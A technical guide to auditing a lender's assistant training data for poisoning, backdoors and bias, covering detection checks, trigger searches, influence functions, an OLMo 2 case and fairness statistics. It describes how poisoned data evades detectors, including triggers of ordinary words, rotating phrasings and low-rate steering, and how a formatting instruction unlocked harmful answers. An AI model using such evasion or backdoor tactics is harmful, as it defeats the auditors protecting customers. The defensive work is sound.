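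Researchers have also found triggers that nobody planted. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model trained on unaltered ImageNet data classify it as "tennis ball", whatever else the picture shows. Other researchers had already found that deer antlers work the same way in CIFAR-10.

Similarly, 200 answers in the lender's data might waive a fee for customers who mention a certain branch. A real promotion at that branch could have produced those records, and so could an attacker who wanted the assistant to waive fees. If the records would be identical either way, any program that reads only the records must give the same verdict in both cases, and it will be wrong in one of them.

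*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) looked for triggers that worked on models trained in the ordinary way. Activation clustering gave similar scores to sets of pictures with and without those triggers.

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that since defenders have to assume something, they should choose an assumption that is hard for an attacker to break. They propose assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. A feature's strength is the effect of adding one more record with that feature to the training data, g(k+1) − g(k), where g(k) is the model's average output on records with the feature when k of them are in the training data. If some natural feature were stronger than the planted one, it would make a better backdoor, and defenders would have no reason to remove the planted one first. The researchers illustrated the idea on CIFAR-10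 by training 100,000 models on random halves of the data. That is not feasible with a large language model, and their practical algorithm uses an approximation.

The result rules out a universal detector, but auditors can usually defend some assumptions, for example that a loan company's customers do not type nonsense words. They can also use evidence from outside the records, by asking the marketing department whether the promotion existed and checking the log to see who added the 200 answers and when. Sometimes the distinction does not matter, because an assistant that waives fees whenever a customer names a branch needs correcting in either case.

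### Threats that this step covers

| Check | What it assumes about the poison | Time for 50,000 records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate search | The attacker reused text | Minutes to run, half a day to read clusters | Poison with varied wording |
| Word frequencies | The trigger is rare in ordinary text | Minutes to run, up to four days to read flags | Triggers made of ordinary words, names or dates |
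| Comparison of workers | A few people wrote most of it | An afternoon | Poison spread thinly over many workers |
| Language-model review | Something in the record looks wrong | Hours to run, about a week to read flags | Records with acceptable answers |
| Activations and gradients | A model processes it differently | A trial training run, an hour or two of computing, days to read flags | Small amounts of poison in varied data |

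Together, these checks protect well against careless or hurried attackers, including anyone who copies a template, inserts a nonsense word or writes openly harmful answers. They partly protect against a few workers who write normal-looking records, mainly because comparing workers does not depend on recognising the poison. They offer little protection against a patient attacker whose triggers are ordinary words and whose answers a reviewer would accept. Draganov and colleagues produced poisoned data that survived all 11 data-level defences they tested. Li, Chen and colleagues (*High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, October 2026) found that selecting records for quality removed many openly harmful ones but kept some that still weakened a model's safety training.

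Several of these checks also flag unusual writing that isn't poisoned, so the auditors should note whose records they delete and give the list to whoever measures bias.

The lender planted 100 poisoned records to test its reviewers, and it can use the same records to measure how well its checks work. Suppose the checks together flag 70 of the 100 and reviewers recognise half of those, for a combined detection rate of 35%. If someone had planted 50 similar records in the vendor's data, the audit would almost certainly have found at least one, which meets the lender's pass mark. If the checks instead flag only two of the 100 and reviewers recognise one, the chance of finding any of the 50 is about 40%, and the lender has to rely much more on testing the trained model.

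## Testing the trained model and tracing behaviour to records

An audit continues after training because some faults appear only in a trained model. A reviewer judges records one at a time, but training combines their effects, so 250 answers that each look acceptable can together make the lender's assistant favour one loan. The starting model may also contain a backdoor, which checking the lender's own records would not reveal.

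The auditors train a trial model on the whole dataset and a control model on the same data without the suspect records. They compare the two models' behaviour and trace any difference to the records that may have caused it. Then they remove those records and train again to see whether the difference disappears.

### A trial model and a clean control

The trial run should use the same starting model and settings as the final training run. The learning rate matters most, since Souly and colleagues needed far fewer poisoned records when it was high. The auditors train the trial model on an isolated machine and never give it to staff or customers.

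Auditors use the earlier checks to decide which records to leave out of the control model's training data. If those checks raised doubts about worker 17 at the vendor, the auditors leave out that worker's 300 records. If nothing stood out, the auditors can train one control without the vendor's 12,000 records and another without the 8,000 public ones.

Leaving out a whole source also removes its useful records. If only the vendor wrote about mortgages, the control will answer mortgage questions badly, and the comparison will show a difference that has nothing to do with poisoning. The auditors can reduce this problem by asking loan officers to write a few hundred mortgage answers for the control.

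Chance also produces differences between models. Suppose each model answers the same 1,000 questions, and the trial model recommends a particular loan in 9% of its answers and the control in 5%. The standard error of the difference is at most about 1.1 percentage points (√(0.09 × 0.91/1,000 + 0.05 × 0.95/1,000)). The gap is 3.5 times that, so random variation in the answers probably doesn't explain it. Random variation in the training is harder to rule out, since Pallakonda and colleagues got very different results from runs that differed only in their random starting point. Auditors can estimate this variation by training a second trial model on the same records with a different random start.

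Auditors can also check whether their tests work. One auditor plants 250 records with a made-up trigger in a copy of the dataset and trains a model on that copy, then a colleague who does not know the trigger tries to find it.

### Comparing answers

Fine-tuning changes a model in many harmless ways, and an auditor has to distinguish the harmful change from these. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea tried to do this in *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) for poisoning that has no trigger word, where the behaviour appears whenever a user makes a certain kind of request. One of their poisoned models mentioned Guatemala in 87% of the verses it wrote.

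Their method compares the fine-tuned model with the model it started from and needs only the outputs of both. It begins by finding the kinds of request on which the two models differ most. The researchers assembled 4,229 prompts covering 141 tasks, and had the starting model continue each prompt for up to 64 tokens. Both models then read the same text, and at each position the software recorded the probabilities that each model gave to the next token. If *p* and *q* are the two sets of probabilities and *m* is their average, the difference between them is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

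JS(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ *pᵢ* log₂(*pᵢ*/*mᵢ*) + ½ Σ *qᵢ* log₂(*qᵢ*/*mᵢ*).

The divergence between two models' next-token predictions is 0 when the predictions are identical and 1 when they have no possible token in common. If one model gives "yes" a 90% chance and "no" 10%, and the other gives each 50%, the divergence is about 0.15. The software averages these values for each task and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

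For each of those three tasks, it collects 90 responses from each model. It then searches for a word or short phrase that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses but in none of the starting model's. If it finds one, it reports poisoning and names the task and the phrase.

The researchers tested the method on 216 poisoned models, half built from Llama-3.1-8B and half from Qwen2.5-7B. They had trained each on 1,000 good records and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. Many of the attacks were weak, and only 53 of the 108 Llama models produced the planted content in at least 60% of responses to the poisoned task. The method correctly identified the poisoned task for 45 of those 53 models, for 56 of all 108 Llama models and for 61 of the 108 Qwen models.

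False alarms were rare. The method flagged one of 30 clean models, and one or two of another 48, depending on the run. The flagged models had picked up harmless habits from their training data, such as writing "make sure" in summaries of conversations. This result depended on the shortlist of three tasks. When the researchers searched all 141 tasks for repeated phrases, they flagged 21 of the 30 clean models.

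An attacker can evade the method in several ways. It flags a phrase only if the phrase appears in at least 60% of responses, so an assistant that steered one customer in ten towards a bad loan would probably pass. In one test, the attacker rotated among five names for the same thing, and no single name reached the threshold. The method also relies on the poisoned task being on its list of tasks. When the researchers removed that task, 100 of the 108 Llama models passed as clean.

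The lender could write its own list of tasks from its threat model and the questions customers ask, and add some that nobody trained the assistant for. It should also keep a longer shortlist. When the researchers spread the good records over 40 or 100 tasks instead of 20, harmless changes pushed the poisoned task out of the top three, so the method identified it for at most two of 12 models. With a shortlist of ten, the method identified it for eight.

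The first stage works about as well with only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. Many commercial services provide these, so the lender could use this stage on a fine-tuned model that it rents and cannot inspect.

### Comparing activations

An auditor who has the model's weights can also compare the activations of the starting model and the fine-tuned one. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) proposes a way to do this without generating any text. The method gives 10 to 30 prompts to both models, takes the activations for the last token of each prompt at a middle layer, and subtracts one set from the other.

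Much of this difference reflects style, such as punctuation and formatting. To remove it, Parekh uses a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. The software discards the features associated with style and computes

*S* = ‖Δ*h*‖²,

where Δ*h* is the remaining difference and *S* is its squared length. It flags a model whose average *S* is well above that of a harmless fine-tuned model. The method therefore needs the weights of both models, a starting model that the auditor trusts, and a clean control.

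Parekh mixed harmful medical advice into good medical advice and reported the results as AUROC, the chance that a contaminated model's score is higher than a clean model's. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With 1% of the records contaminated, the AUROC was 1.000. For two harmless changes, a legal persona and random text, the AUROC stayed at about 0.5.

The abstract gives the 1% result for four kinds of model, but the detailed figures cover only a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. At 5% contamination, three of the four kinds reached an AUROC of at least 0.95 and the fourth about 0.82. On the Qwen model, the AUROC also fell to between 0.82 and 0.86 when Parekh fine-tuned with a small LoRA adapter, a popular method that uses less compute and restricts how the weights can change. A lender that fine-tunes this way should expect a similar drop.

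Clean and contaminated scores were 3.28 standard deviations apart at 1% contamination and only 3.67 apart at 20%. If the score measured the amount of harmful data, the gap should have been much larger at 20%. Parekh's estimate that the method could detect contamination as low as 0.3% is doubtful because it depends on the score rising in proportion to contamination.

Parekh also argues that tests of a model's answers cannot detect contamination below 7.5%, because no harmful answers appeared below that level. But those tests used 30 prompts. Even if none of 30 answers is harmful, the true rate of harmful answers could be as high as about 10%, so more prompts might have revealed the problem. None of the contaminated models had a trigger, so the method's performance on backdoors is unknown.

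Other results on activations are less encouraging. When Sun and colleagues compared each model's internal activations with the starting model's, the poisoned task ranked in the top three for at most 29 of the 108 Llama models, against 73 when they compared next-token probabilities. Adding clean fine-tuned models as a reference raised the figure to all 108. But in three pairs of models that they examined closely, the same technique also ranked the task first in a model that had learned it from clean records. The technique finds what training changed, so someone still has to decide whether the change is harmful.

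### Searching for a trigger

Comparing a model with its starting model cannot reveal a backdoor that was already in the starting model, because both have it. Ordinary questions will not reveal it either, because they lack the trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether an auditor could find the trigger itself. They built about 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, and trained matching clean controls. The auditor had the weights and knew which behaviour to worry about, but had neither the training data nor a trusted starting model.

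The backdoors were hard to detect with routine tests. Average accuracy on four tests of general ability stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of the clean controls. On TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions, some differences reached 10 points, in opposite directions for different kinds of backdoor. A surprising score on such a test justifies a closer look but does not identify the backdoor.

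In the best method, the researchers inserted each of about 24,000 tokens into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack and in the top three in 17. Three programs that search for harmful inputs by following gradients never found the trigger.

This was a favourable test, because the researchers had put the real trigger among the candidates and inserted each candidate at the position used in training. It also took about 3.6 million responses per model. The same search cannot cover two-word triggers, because 24,000 tokens form 576 million ordered pairs.

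The search also finds many words that nobody planted. In one Llama model, half of the candidates made the model comply with at least 53% of harmful requests. In one Qwen model that labelled messages as safe or unsafe, the real trigger ranked first, but 97% of random tokens also changed the label, so the ranking was uninformative. In another case the real trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model whose behaviour changes this easily is suspicious anyway. The lender could also test the top candidates on its clean control model, since an effect that appears in both models probably did not come from the suspect records.

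The researchers trained some models to respond to various phrases for Joe Biden. In one of these models, phrases for Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered the behaviour in up to 97% of tests. An auditor who tries a range of company or branch names may therefore set off a backdoor without guessing the exact trigger.

The lender also has its training records, an advantage over the auditor in *ToxScreen*. The word-frequency check has already listed words that are unusually common in the vendor's data. Trying the top 300 in each of 150 prompts takes 45,000 responses, which one machine can generate. The auditors can add the names, dates and phrases from their threat model and try them in pairs.

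Tools that reconstruct triggers do not work on poisoning without a trigger word. Sun and colleagues tested an earlier tool of this kind, which succeeded on two of four models that had a trigger and flagged none of 18 models with a poisoned task.

Auditors can also have a trusted language model question the suspect one and report anything strange. Hughes and colleagues cite work in which some tampered models revealed the tampering when asked the right questions, but they did not test this approach themselves. Until someone measures how often it misses a planted backdoor, it can supplement the other tests but should not replace them.

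### Influence functions

Suppose that the trial model recommends one loan to anybody who mentions a certain branch, and the control does not. Data attribution estimates which records caused this. The most direct method would be to remove one record, train again, see whether the behaviour changes, and repeat this for all 50,000 records. Influence functions estimate the same result without the retraining:

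influence(*z*, *q*) = ∇L(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*).

Here *z* is a training record and *q* is the query, the customer's question together with the bad answer. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. The gradient ∇L(*z*) is how the loss on the record changes with each weight, and ∇L(*q*) is the same for the query. H is the Hessian, a table of how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. A record has a high score if changing the weights to predict it better also makes the bad answer more likely, after allowing for curvature.

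The curvature of the loss can change the ranking. Suppose a model has only two weights, and the query's gradient is (2, 1), record A's is (2, 0) and record B's is (0, 3). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives A a score of 4 and B a score of 3. But if the loss curves four times as sharply along the first weight as along the second, the same push moves the first weight only a quarter as far. Dividing the first weight's contribution by four reduces A's score to 1 and leaves B's at 3, so B now ranks above A.

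A model with 8 billion parameters has a Hessian with 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so practical methods approximate it. They also compress each record's gradient, because the full gradients of a large dataset take up too much space. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compressed the gradients further than earlier methods and estimated the curvature from the compressed versions. This let them score 3.8 million fine-tuning records for a model with 70 billion parameters. Their method needed up to 20 times less storage than a leading earlier method.

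The theory behind the formula does not quite fit neural networks. It assumes that developers train until the loss reaches a minimum, which they rarely do. The formula also estimates the effect of removing a single record. If 250 poisoned records all train the model to do the same thing, removing one may change almost nothing, so each can have a low score even though together they caused the behaviour.

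Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether the highest-scoring records contain what the model learned from. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens of text. For each of several grammatical patterns and facts, they also trained a model on the same text without the sentences that contained it. They kept only the test questions that the model trained on the full text got right and the other model got wrong, so they could be fairly sure which sentences had taught the model the answer. They then checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences were among those sentences.

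Up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained one grammatical pattern, but at best 30% contained another. For facts, the best figures were 35% on one collection of text and 26% on another. Many of the other high-scoring sentences were more loosely relevant, such as a sentence mentioning only Paris for a fact linking Paris and France. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences for a fact contained only one of the fact's two names, and 19% contained both.

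A keyword search did better on one pattern, finding it 100% of the time, and about as well on another, but it did worse on the remaining patterns and on facts. The models were much smaller than the lender's, and the researchers trained each only once, so the percentages may not carry over. Auditors should treat a high influence score as a lead and also run a keyword search, because it takes seconds.

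### Tracing with activations

Using activations reduces the computation needed to compare a record with a bad answer. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called RepT. For each record, RepT stores the activations at the end of the question, which summarise what the model has read, and the gradient at the first token of the answer, which shows how those activations would have to change to produce that answer. It does the same for the bad answer and ranks the records by their similarity to it.

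The researchers fine-tuned three models on 5,000 records, 250 of which contained a trigger. When RepT ranked the training records for a response that the trigger had set off, at least 99.9% of its top 100 were poisoned. The figure for the best of six gradient-based methods was between 5% and 10%, depending on the model, and random ranking would give about 5%. On a separate task of tracing harmful answers in a 7-billion-parameter model, RepT took 22 minutes, compared with 20 hours for standard influence functions.

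All the poisoned records in the backdoor test shared one trigger and one kind of answer, so they were easy to match. RepT also needs a bad answer to start from, so the lender's auditors can't use it to trace a backdoor they never set off.

### The OLMo 2 case

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, carried out the whole procedure on OLMo 2, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, from discovering a behaviour to retraining without the records responsible. The model's developers published its training data and intermediate versions, so outsiders can repeat the training.

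The researchers compared two versions, from before and after the final stage of preference training. That stage used 378,341 preference pairs, which the developers had produced automatically. For each prompt, the developers collected responses from a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. The highest-graded response became the accepted one, and a random choice from the rest became the rejected one.

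The researchers began without any particular fault in mind. They took a random sample of real users' prompts and collected an answer to each from both versions of the model. They fed both answers through the earlier version, averaged the activations over each answer, and subtracted the average for the earlier version's answer from the average for the later version's. The resulting vector represents how the preference training changed the answer to that prompt. They did the same with the accepted and rejected responses in a sample of preference pairs, which gave a vector for what each pair trains the model to do.

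They compared every prompt's vector *v* with every pair's vector *w* by cosine similarity,

cos(*v*, *w*) = *v*·*w* / (‖*v*‖ ‖*w*‖),

which is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A clustering program then put similar prompts next to each other, and similar pairs next to each other, so that groups stood out as blocks in a large grid.

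Most blocks were harmless. One showed that the later version had learned to put titles in bold, and another that it gave longer replies to greetings such as "Hi". But one block contained harmful requests with detailed instructions. The earlier version refused these requests and the later version carried them out. In that block's preference pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

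The researchers then found that adding a harmless formatting instruction could make the model comply with a harmful request. In one example, a user asks for something harmful to say when yelling at their parents. The later version refused this request but complied about 7% of the time when the user added a 50-word limit. Other harmless additions, such as a request for formal English, had a similar effect. Standard safety tests usually leave out such additions, so they would miss the problem.

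To find the responsible pairs, the researchers needed a more precise description of the behaviour. They had a language model write 8,000 harmful requests and kept 150 for which only the later version gave harmful answers, and only when the formatting instruction was present. They averaged the 150 difference vectors to get their search vector. As a check, they added twice this vector to the earlier version's activations. This raised its rate of harmful answers to requests with a formatting instruction from 0% to 29% and had little effect on its answers to harmful requests without one.

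They ranked all 378,341 pairs by similarity to the search vector. For comparison, they ranked them with a gradient method related to influence functions and with a language model that judged how much more toxic the accepted response was than the rejected one. For each ranking, they changed the top pairs, repeated the preference training, and measured harmful answers to 120 requests, with 100 responses to each. With the data unchanged, 7.63% of the answers were harmful.

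| How they chose the pairs | Cost of ranking | Harmful answers after removing 3,000 | After removing 30,000 | After switching the labels of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | None | 6.78% | 6.67% | 4.96% |
| Gradients | $320 | 3.75% | 5.78% | 2.51% |
| Language-model judge | $500 | 3.48% | 3.61% | 3.73% |
| Activations | $30 | 5.13% | 2.86% | 1.66% |

Removing the top 30,000 pairs in the activation ranking, about 8% of the data, reduced harmful answers by 63%. Switching the labels of those pairs, so that training favoured the refusal, reduced harmful answers by 78%. But switching made the model worse at mathematics and more likely to refuse safe requests, while removal did little damage. Switching the labels of 30,000 random pairs reduced harmful answers by 35%, so the choice of pairs accounts for only part of the 78% reduction.

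The activation method was the weakest of the three when the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs. An auditor who can remove only a few records might do better with the language-model judge. The $30 also covers only the ranking. To choose the 150 requests, the researchers generated 3.2 million responses and had a language model score them. The judge did not need this preparation, although someone would still have had to know to look for toxicity.

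Tracing the pairs to the models that had written them worked best. Four of the 20 source models supplied a disproportionate share of the pairs at the top of the ranking. The researchers used a variant of the activation method to choose four over-represented models and removed every pair those models had written. Harmful answers fell by 85% and mathematics scores held up. The lender can trace records in a similar way, using the worker number in its provenance record. If worker 17 wrote most of the top 300 traced records, the auditors should read everything else that worker 17 wrote.

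The behaviour resembles a backdoor because a harmless phrase unlocks harmful answers, but it came from an automatic process that sometimes graded compliance above refusal, not from an attacker. An auditor who found it in the lender's model would have good reason to suspect an attack, and might not be able to tell from the records alone whether there had been one.

This is one behaviour in one family of models, and deletion has been less effective in other work. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning records for each of four models, then tried to change how often the models declined to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the selected records or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses in the same records had strong effects.

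They saw much the same with safety refusals in OLMo 2 7B. Deleting the records that supposedly weakened refusal slightly worsened the score on one safety test, from 0.792 to 0.784, while rewriting them improved it to 0.831. One likely reason for the difference from the OLMo 2 case is that the preference pairs at the top of that ranking taught the bad behaviour directly, whereas a habit such as admitting ignorance may depend on thousands of records that each contribute a little.

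The lender's auditors should therefore retrain the model without the traced records before they conclude that those records caused the behaviour. They should also train a model with the same number of randomly chosen records removed instead, since Xiao and Aranguri found that even random changes affected the result. If the branch's customers still get the strange recommendation after the top 300 records are removed, the auditors have either missed some of the records or traced the wrong ones.

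### Drift and poisoning after release

Once the assistant is in use, its answers may get worse without any attack, because customers start asking about things that the training data did not cover. Such drift can be sudden, so it does not always fit the rule of thumb from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners that drift is gradual and an attack abrupt. One of their own examples of drift, a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, would cause an abrupt change. Similarly, if the lender renamed its main loan, the assistant would start giving wrong answers that day.

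Attacks can also be gradual. In a system that keeps learning from its users, an attacker can submit a few bad records each week, and the decline in performance will look like drift.

A backdoor that an attacker uses sparingly may not show up in the totals. Suppose the assistant answers 10,000 questions a day and gets 94% of them right. The daily number of correct answers would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 24. An attacker who used the trigger in 20 conversations would change that number by at most 20, too few to notice. The date trigger in *SilentCall* would cause an abrupt change for every user at once, so the rule would detect it, but only after the attack had begun.

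The lender has a better test, because its assistant does not learn after release. If the hash of the model file still matches, nobody has changed the weights, and the cause must be the customers' questions or the software and data around the model. Staff can then give the clean control the recent customer questions. If both models do badly, the questions have probably changed. If only the assistant gives strange answers, the questions that produced them may contain a trigger, and the auditors can start tracing from those answers.

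## Auditing the data for bias

Even if nobody has planted anything in the lender's transcripts, the assistant can learn from them to treat some customers worse than others. The auditors check for this by comparing groups of customers, first in the transcripts and then in the trained model's answers.

### The decision, the groups and the reference population

The auditors first name a decision that the model will influence, because a dataset can be skewed for one purpose and fine for another. The lender's assistant will tell customers whether they can get a fee refunded, so the auditors take the 5,000 transcripts in which a customer asked for a refund. Then they name the groups that might fare differently, such as customers who write English as a second language. The earlier filters may also have flagged these customers' messages too often. Readers of the transcripts mark 1,000 of the writers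 as second-language and 4,000 as fluent.

The auditors also need a reference population, meaning the people whom the data ought to resemble. The representation ratio compares the two:

representation ratio = group's share of the data / group's share of the reference population.

Second-language writers make up 20% of the refund transcripts. If they are 25% of all the lender's customers, the ratio of the two shares is 0.8. If they are 32% of the customers who asked for a refund by any channel, including the telephone, it is about 0.63. The second reference group suits this decision better because it covers the people who wanted refunds. As with the pass marks, the auditors should choose the reference group before they count.

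### Comparing decisions between groups

The transcripts record what the lender's staff decided, and a customer with a receipt for the payment had a better chance.

| | Fluent writers | Second-language writers |
|---|---|---|
| With a receipt | 2,100 of 3,000 approved (70%) | 300 of 500 approved (60%) |
| Without a receipt | 300 of 1,000 approved (30%) | 150 of 500 approved (30%) |
| All requests | 2,400 of 4,000 approved (60%) | 450 of 1,000 approved (45%) |

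The usual measures compare the two groups' approval rates, *r*_F and *r*_S. The difference, *r*_F − *r*_S, is 15 percentage points, and the ratio, *r*_S / *r*_F, is 0.75.

Part of the difference arises because fewer second-language writers had receipts. To separate this from different treatment of similar requests, let *w* be the share of a group's requests of each kind *k* (with or without a receipt). Then

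*r*_F − *r*_S = Σ (*w*_F,k − *w*_S,k) *r*_F,k + Σ *w*_S,k (*r*_F,k − *r*_S,k).

The first sum is the effect of the mix of cases: (0.75 − 0.5) × 70 + (0.25 − 0.5) × 30 = 10 points. The second is the effect of treatment: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 points. The split depends on which group's approval rates the auditors apply to the mix. With the second-language rates, each part comes to 7.5 points, so careful auditors report both versions. The gap among customers with receipts is more than four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

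The auditors cannot tell from these figures whether the data are fair. The lender may have explained how to get a receipt only in difficult English, which would make it partly responsible for the 10 points that come from the mix of cases. The second-language writers with receipts may more often have applied after a deadline that the auditors did not take into account, which would explain the 5 points without bias. Customers who gave up before writing do not appear in the data. The auditors can test some of these explanations by adding the date of each request to the comparison, but not those that depend on facts nobody recorded.

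The ratio of 0.75 is below the threshold in the four-fifths rule, which American federal agencies adopted in 1978 for hiring and promotion. Under the rule, the agencies would generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure put the group at a disadvantage. An auditor can use the rule to decide where to look harder. A ratio below 0.8 does not prove discrimination, particularly in a small sample, and discrimination is still possible when the ratio is higher. If a firm approved 99% of one group and 95% of another, the ratio would be 0.96, yet the second group would be five times as likely to be refused. The lender's records fail the rule overall but pass it for each kind of request, with ratios of 0.86 for requests with a receipt and 1 for those without.

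### Words and images that go with a group

Approval rates leave out how staff wrote to and about each group. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often a word *w* occurs with a group *g* than it would if the two were unrelated:

PMI(*g*, *w*) = log₂ [ P(*g*, *w*) / (P(*g*) P(*w*)) ].

Suppose the word "fraud" appears in 300 of the 5,000 refund transcripts and 120 of those involve second-language writers. Then P(*g*, *w*) is 0.024, P(*g*) is 0.2 and P(*w*) is 0.06, so the PMI is log₂ 2, or 1. "Fraud" occurs with the group twice as often as it would by chance, and an assistant trained on these records may become more likely to treat second-language writers as suspicious.

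PMI exaggerates the importance of rare words. A word that occurs three times, always with second-language writers, has a PMI of 2.3, but among 10,000 words that each occur three times, about 80 would fit that pattern by chance. Auditors therefore add a binomial test, which calculates how likely the count would be if the word were unrelated to the group. For "fraud", the expected count is 60 with a standard deviation of about 7, so chance is very unlikely to explain a count of 120. *Analyzing Bias in Swiss Federal Supreme Court Judgments* (2025) used such a test on court records and found that words for "victim" and "entitled" were associated with dismissed cases, regardless of language. Those cases may have been dismissed for sound legal reasons, so someone has to read a sample of them.

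The largest audit of this kind covers LAION-400M, one of the image collections that an attacker could have poisoned by buying expired domains. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) found nearly 200 million people in its pictures. Three existing models labelled a sample of them by apparent gender and apparent race or ethnicity. The researchers kept the labels on which the models agreed, trained classifiers on them, and used those classifiers to label everyone else.

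About 42% of the people were men and 35% were women. White people made up about 28%, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group, though the classifier could not assign a race or ethnicity to more than half of the people. The researchers then compared each group's usual share with its share in captions containing any of 63 words related to crime. In those captions, men's share rose by 57%, Black people's by 51% and Middle Eastern people's by 206% (a PMI of about 1.6), while the shares of White and East Asian people fell by 22%.

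These figures describe captions, so they measure what publishers chose to write beside photographs, not who commits crimes. They also depend on the classifier's guesses about appearance. The researchers checked 648 pictures against human labels with Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement *p*_o for the agreement *p*_e that chance would produce:

κ = (*p*_o − *p*_e) / (1 − *p*_e).

Agreement (kappa) was 0.638 between the classifier and the human labellers and 0.654 between the two humans. So the classifier did almost as well as a second person would have, on a question that people often answer differently.

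### The people who wrote the labels

The lender should calculate kappa for its own readers. If two readers each mark a fifth of the customers as second-language writers, they will agree on 68% of customers by chance. If they agree on 92%, kappa is only 0.75, because it measures agreement beyond chance.

The auditors also calculate the approval gap separately for each member of staff who decided refunds. Suppose one team handled 200 of the 500 second-language requests with receipts and approved 90, while everyone else approved 210 of the other 300. The other staff's approval rate would be 70%, the same as the rate for fluent writers with receipts, so the whole gap would come from that team. The lender could then correct that team's decisions and keep the rest.

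Some skews may affect everyone who works under the same conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that tired or distressed raters may reward different answers than they otherwise would. These effects would mostly cancel out over many labels if each rater's mood varied independently around a normal level, but not if a whole workforce did stressful work for months. The paper proposes a way to test this hypothesis but reports no measurements yet. If its vendor recorded when each worker wrote each record, the lender could at least compare labels from the start and end of a shift.

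### Preference data

Preference pairs are harder to audit because nobody writes down why one response won. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a way to work this out and applied it to seven datasets:

1. Software turns both responses into embeddings and subtracts one from the other.
2. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Parekh used on activations, rewrites each difference as a few of 32 features.
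3. A language model reads pairs with high values of a feature and describes it, for example as "refuses user's request".
4. A regression estimates how much each feature affects which response wins.

The regression is

P(the first response wins) = σ(α + β*z* + γ*x*),

where *z* is the feature, *x* is the difference in length, and σ converts any number into a probability. The length term matters because raters often favour longer answers.

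The preferences recorded in the datasets conflicted. In LMArena, where members of the public compare answers from anonymous models, refusing a request reduced a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the winner was often a response with unsafe content. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of ratings from paid workers, complying with violent or illegal requests reduced the chance of winning by 14 points. Jokes made a response more likely to win in the Reddit and LMArena data but less likely in the other datasets. A developer who mixes these datasets may therefore train a model on conflicting preferences without knowing it.

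Some patterns are easy to misread. In the Community Alignment dataset, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although three-quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The researchers read the examples and concluded that the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability, so raters were probably rejecting irrelevant answers. A model trained on this data could still learn to avoid the subject when a user asks about it.

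This kind of audit can lead directly to a repair. The researchers reversed the labels of the 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model, which learns from preference pairs to score responses. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), and its other scores did not change significantly.

A preference dataset also cannot show a preference about a trait that never differs between the responses being compared. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that ethical considerations were a relevant difference in 48% of the pairs in PRISM, a dataset about contested values, but in only 19% of the pairs in general arena data. The lender should therefore check that the responses in its own preference pairs sometimes differ in how politely they refuse a refund, or the model will learn nothing from them about politeness.

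The lender also needs to know who the raters were. Public preference datasets rarely include this information, according to *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), which used PRISM because it has detailed demographics for each rater. If a vendor cannot provide rater demographics, the auditors cannot calculate a representation ratio for the raters and should say so in their report.

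### Models as judges and writers

Developers increasingly use models in place of human raters, and these models have biases too. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. They used rules to translate every text from mainstream American English into African American Language, then compared how often each model scored the better response higher before and after translation. All 17 did worse on the translations, by about 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

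The models also gave the translated responses lower scores. But on pairs written by people, 11 of the 17 models scored the African American Language version higher on average, although several of the differences were tiny. Neither test is decisive, because the rule-based translations may read unnaturally and the human-written texts came without a prompt. The loss of accuracy is better evidence that these models work less well for speakers of the dialect.

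The lender could run a similar test before it lets a language model judge its records. Staff rewrite 200 second-language refund requests in fluent English without changing the facts, and the model decides both versions. Suppose it approves only the fluent version in 24 pairs and only the original in 8. McNemar's test, which Mire and colleagues also used, ignores the pairs with matching decisions and compares the other two counts, *b* and *c*:

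(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 16² / 32 = 8.

A value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, so the judge is probably reacting to the language. This test avoids the receipt problem because the two versions of each request describe the same case.

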